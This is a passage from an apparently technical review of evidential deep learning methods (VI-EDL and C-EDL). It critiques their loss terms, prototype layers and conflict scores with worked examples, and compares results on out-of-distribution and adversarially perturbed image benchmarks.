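VI-EDL, the method of Tang and colleagues, treats the class probabilities as hidden variables and uses the Dirichlet distribution to approximate their distribution given the input. This is variational inference, and it leads to the squared-error loss plus VI-EDL's penalty on evidence for every class.

The penalty limits overconfidence, but it belongs to the family that Shen and colleagues analyse. Its weight, which Tang and colleagues tune on validation data, still partly determines the total evidence. The variational derivation explains why the loss has its form, but the evidence is still not a count of observations.

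The last layer adds a firm limit. For each class, the network learns a prototype r_k, a list of numbers that represents a typical member. The evidence for an input with features z is

e_k = softplus(γ · (cos(z, r_k) − m))

The cosine is 1 when the features point in the same direction as the prototype and 0 when they are at right angles to it. The network also learns the scale γ and the margin m. No class can receive more evidence than softplus(γ(1 − m)), however large the features are, which addresses the failure on medical scans.

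The margin matters for dissonance. Suppose that the cat and dog prototypes are at right angles and the look-alike's features lie exactly between them, so its cosine with each is 0.71. With an invented scale of 20, two margins give:

| Margin | Evidence, clear cat | Evidence per class, look-alike | Vacuity, look-alike | Dissonance, look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
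| 0.8 | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.13 |

The same features produce conflicting evidence with the lower margin but a lack of evidence with the higher one, because neither prototype is then close enough. A high margin may help to reject unfamiliar images, but it can also make ambiguous familiar images look unfamiliar. Tang and colleagues do not measure dissonance or compare these two groups of images.

In their ablation, the two changes worked best together. The AUROC on SVHN was 33.3 with neither, 81.5 with the prototype layer alone, 82.5 with the penalty alone and 93.6 with both. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 66.9% to 92.3% in the full version.

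Absolute uncertainty values differ considerably between methods. On photographs of ordinary driving scenes, average uncertainty was 0.23 with the adjustable prior weight, 0.25 with another recent evidential method and 0.41 with VI-EDL. If these values are vacuities, average dissonance could be at most 0.77, 0.75 and 0.59 respectively. A dissonance threshold chosen for one of these networks would not carry over to the others.

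### Comparing transformed copies of an input

Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, correct the evidence after training. Their method, C-EDL, makes small changes to an input that should not affect its label, and checks whether the network's output stays the same:

1. Create several transformed copies of the input and run the trained network on each.
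2. For each class, divide the standard deviation of its Dirichlet parameter across the copies by the mean, then average over the classes. This measures instability.
3. Within each copy, compare the classes in pairs to measure how closely they compete, and average the result over the copies.
4. Combine the two measures into a single conflict score C.
5. Average the Dirichlet parameters over the copies and multiply them all by exp(−δC), where δ controls the strength of the correction.

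The expected class probabilities keep their proportions, but the total falls when conflict is high. Dissonance needs only one output and has no equivalent of step 2. Instability is zero when every copy gives evidence of (49, 49), and also when every copy gives (98, 0).

Step 3 looks more like dissonance. For each copy, the competition score is

1 − exp(−β Σ_{i<j} [ (min(α_i, α_j) / max(α_i, α_j)) · (2 min(α_i, α_j) / S) ]²)

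where β is a scaling constant. The formula uses the Dirichlet parameters α instead of belief masses, so equal parameters count as competition even if there is no evidence behind them. With β = 1:

| Input | Dissonance | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, evidence (98, 0) | 0 | 0.00 |
| Two classes, evidence (49, 49) | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Two classes, no evidence | 0 | 0.63 |
| Ten classes, 45 units for each of two | 0.90 | 0.58 |
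| Ten classes, no evidence | 0 | 0.83 |

With two classes, the look-alike and the car get the same score, and with ten classes, the input with no evidence scores higher than the two-way tie. The score therefore measures uncertainty in general. It suits a method that only has to reject doubtful inputs, but it can't replace dissonance as a sign of conflicting evidence.

The correction can also produce invalid opinions. For the car, the Dirichlet parameters are (1, 1). If all copies agree, δ is 1, and the combined score equals the competition score, the correction reduces both parameters to about 0.53. The belief masses are then −0.44 each and vacuity is 1.88. The result still indicates high uncertainty, but dissonance is undefined. Multiplying the evidence instead of the parameters would avoid this.

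Barker and colleagues measure OOD detection by coverage, the percentage of inputs that the system accepts after applying a threshold. Coverage should be high for familiar inputs and low for unfamiliar ones. The table gives the coverage of unfamiliar images for networks trained on MNIST digits. KMNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters, and EMNIST handwritten letters. The prior-weight column shows results for an earlier version of Chen, Gao and Xu's method.

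| Unfamiliar images | Standard network | Adjustable prior weight | Copies averaged, no correction | C-EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.52 | 2.34 | 1.96 | 2.00 |
| KMNIST | 3.23 | 3.21 | 2.21 | 1.90 |
| EMNIST | 10.74 | 10.06 | 8.88 | 8.93 |

C-EDL accepts fewer unfamiliar images than the standard network on all three sets, but averaging the copies without the conflict score achieves almost the same result. Adding the score helps only on KMNIST, by 0.3 points. Both versions also accept fewer familiar digits than the standard network. In the KMNIST comparison, for example, C-EDL lowers coverage of familiar digits from 95.4% to 92.4%, so some of the improvement may come from a stricter threshold. AUROC would separate the effect of a stricter threshold from better detection.

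The correction has a larger effect when the differing outputs come from dropout instead of transformed copies. With dropout, averaging alone accepts 7.55% of Fashion-MNIST images, and adding the correction lowers this to 1.77%. Coverage of familiar digits drops by only 1.2 points, so a stricter threshold is unlikely to explain most of the difference. Averaging over dropout runs seems to leave more conflict for the score to measure.

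The largest gains are on images that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the network. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the standard network accepted 52.2% of these images, compared with 16.4% for averaged copies and 15.5% for C-EDL. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, C-EDL reduced acceptance of altered images from 20.0% to 1.25%. These attacks can give an unfamiliar image high total evidence, which lowers its vacuity and lets its dissonance take almost any value. Running the network on several copies of an image can reveal that the evidence is unstable. Neither vacuity nor dissonance can show this from a single output.
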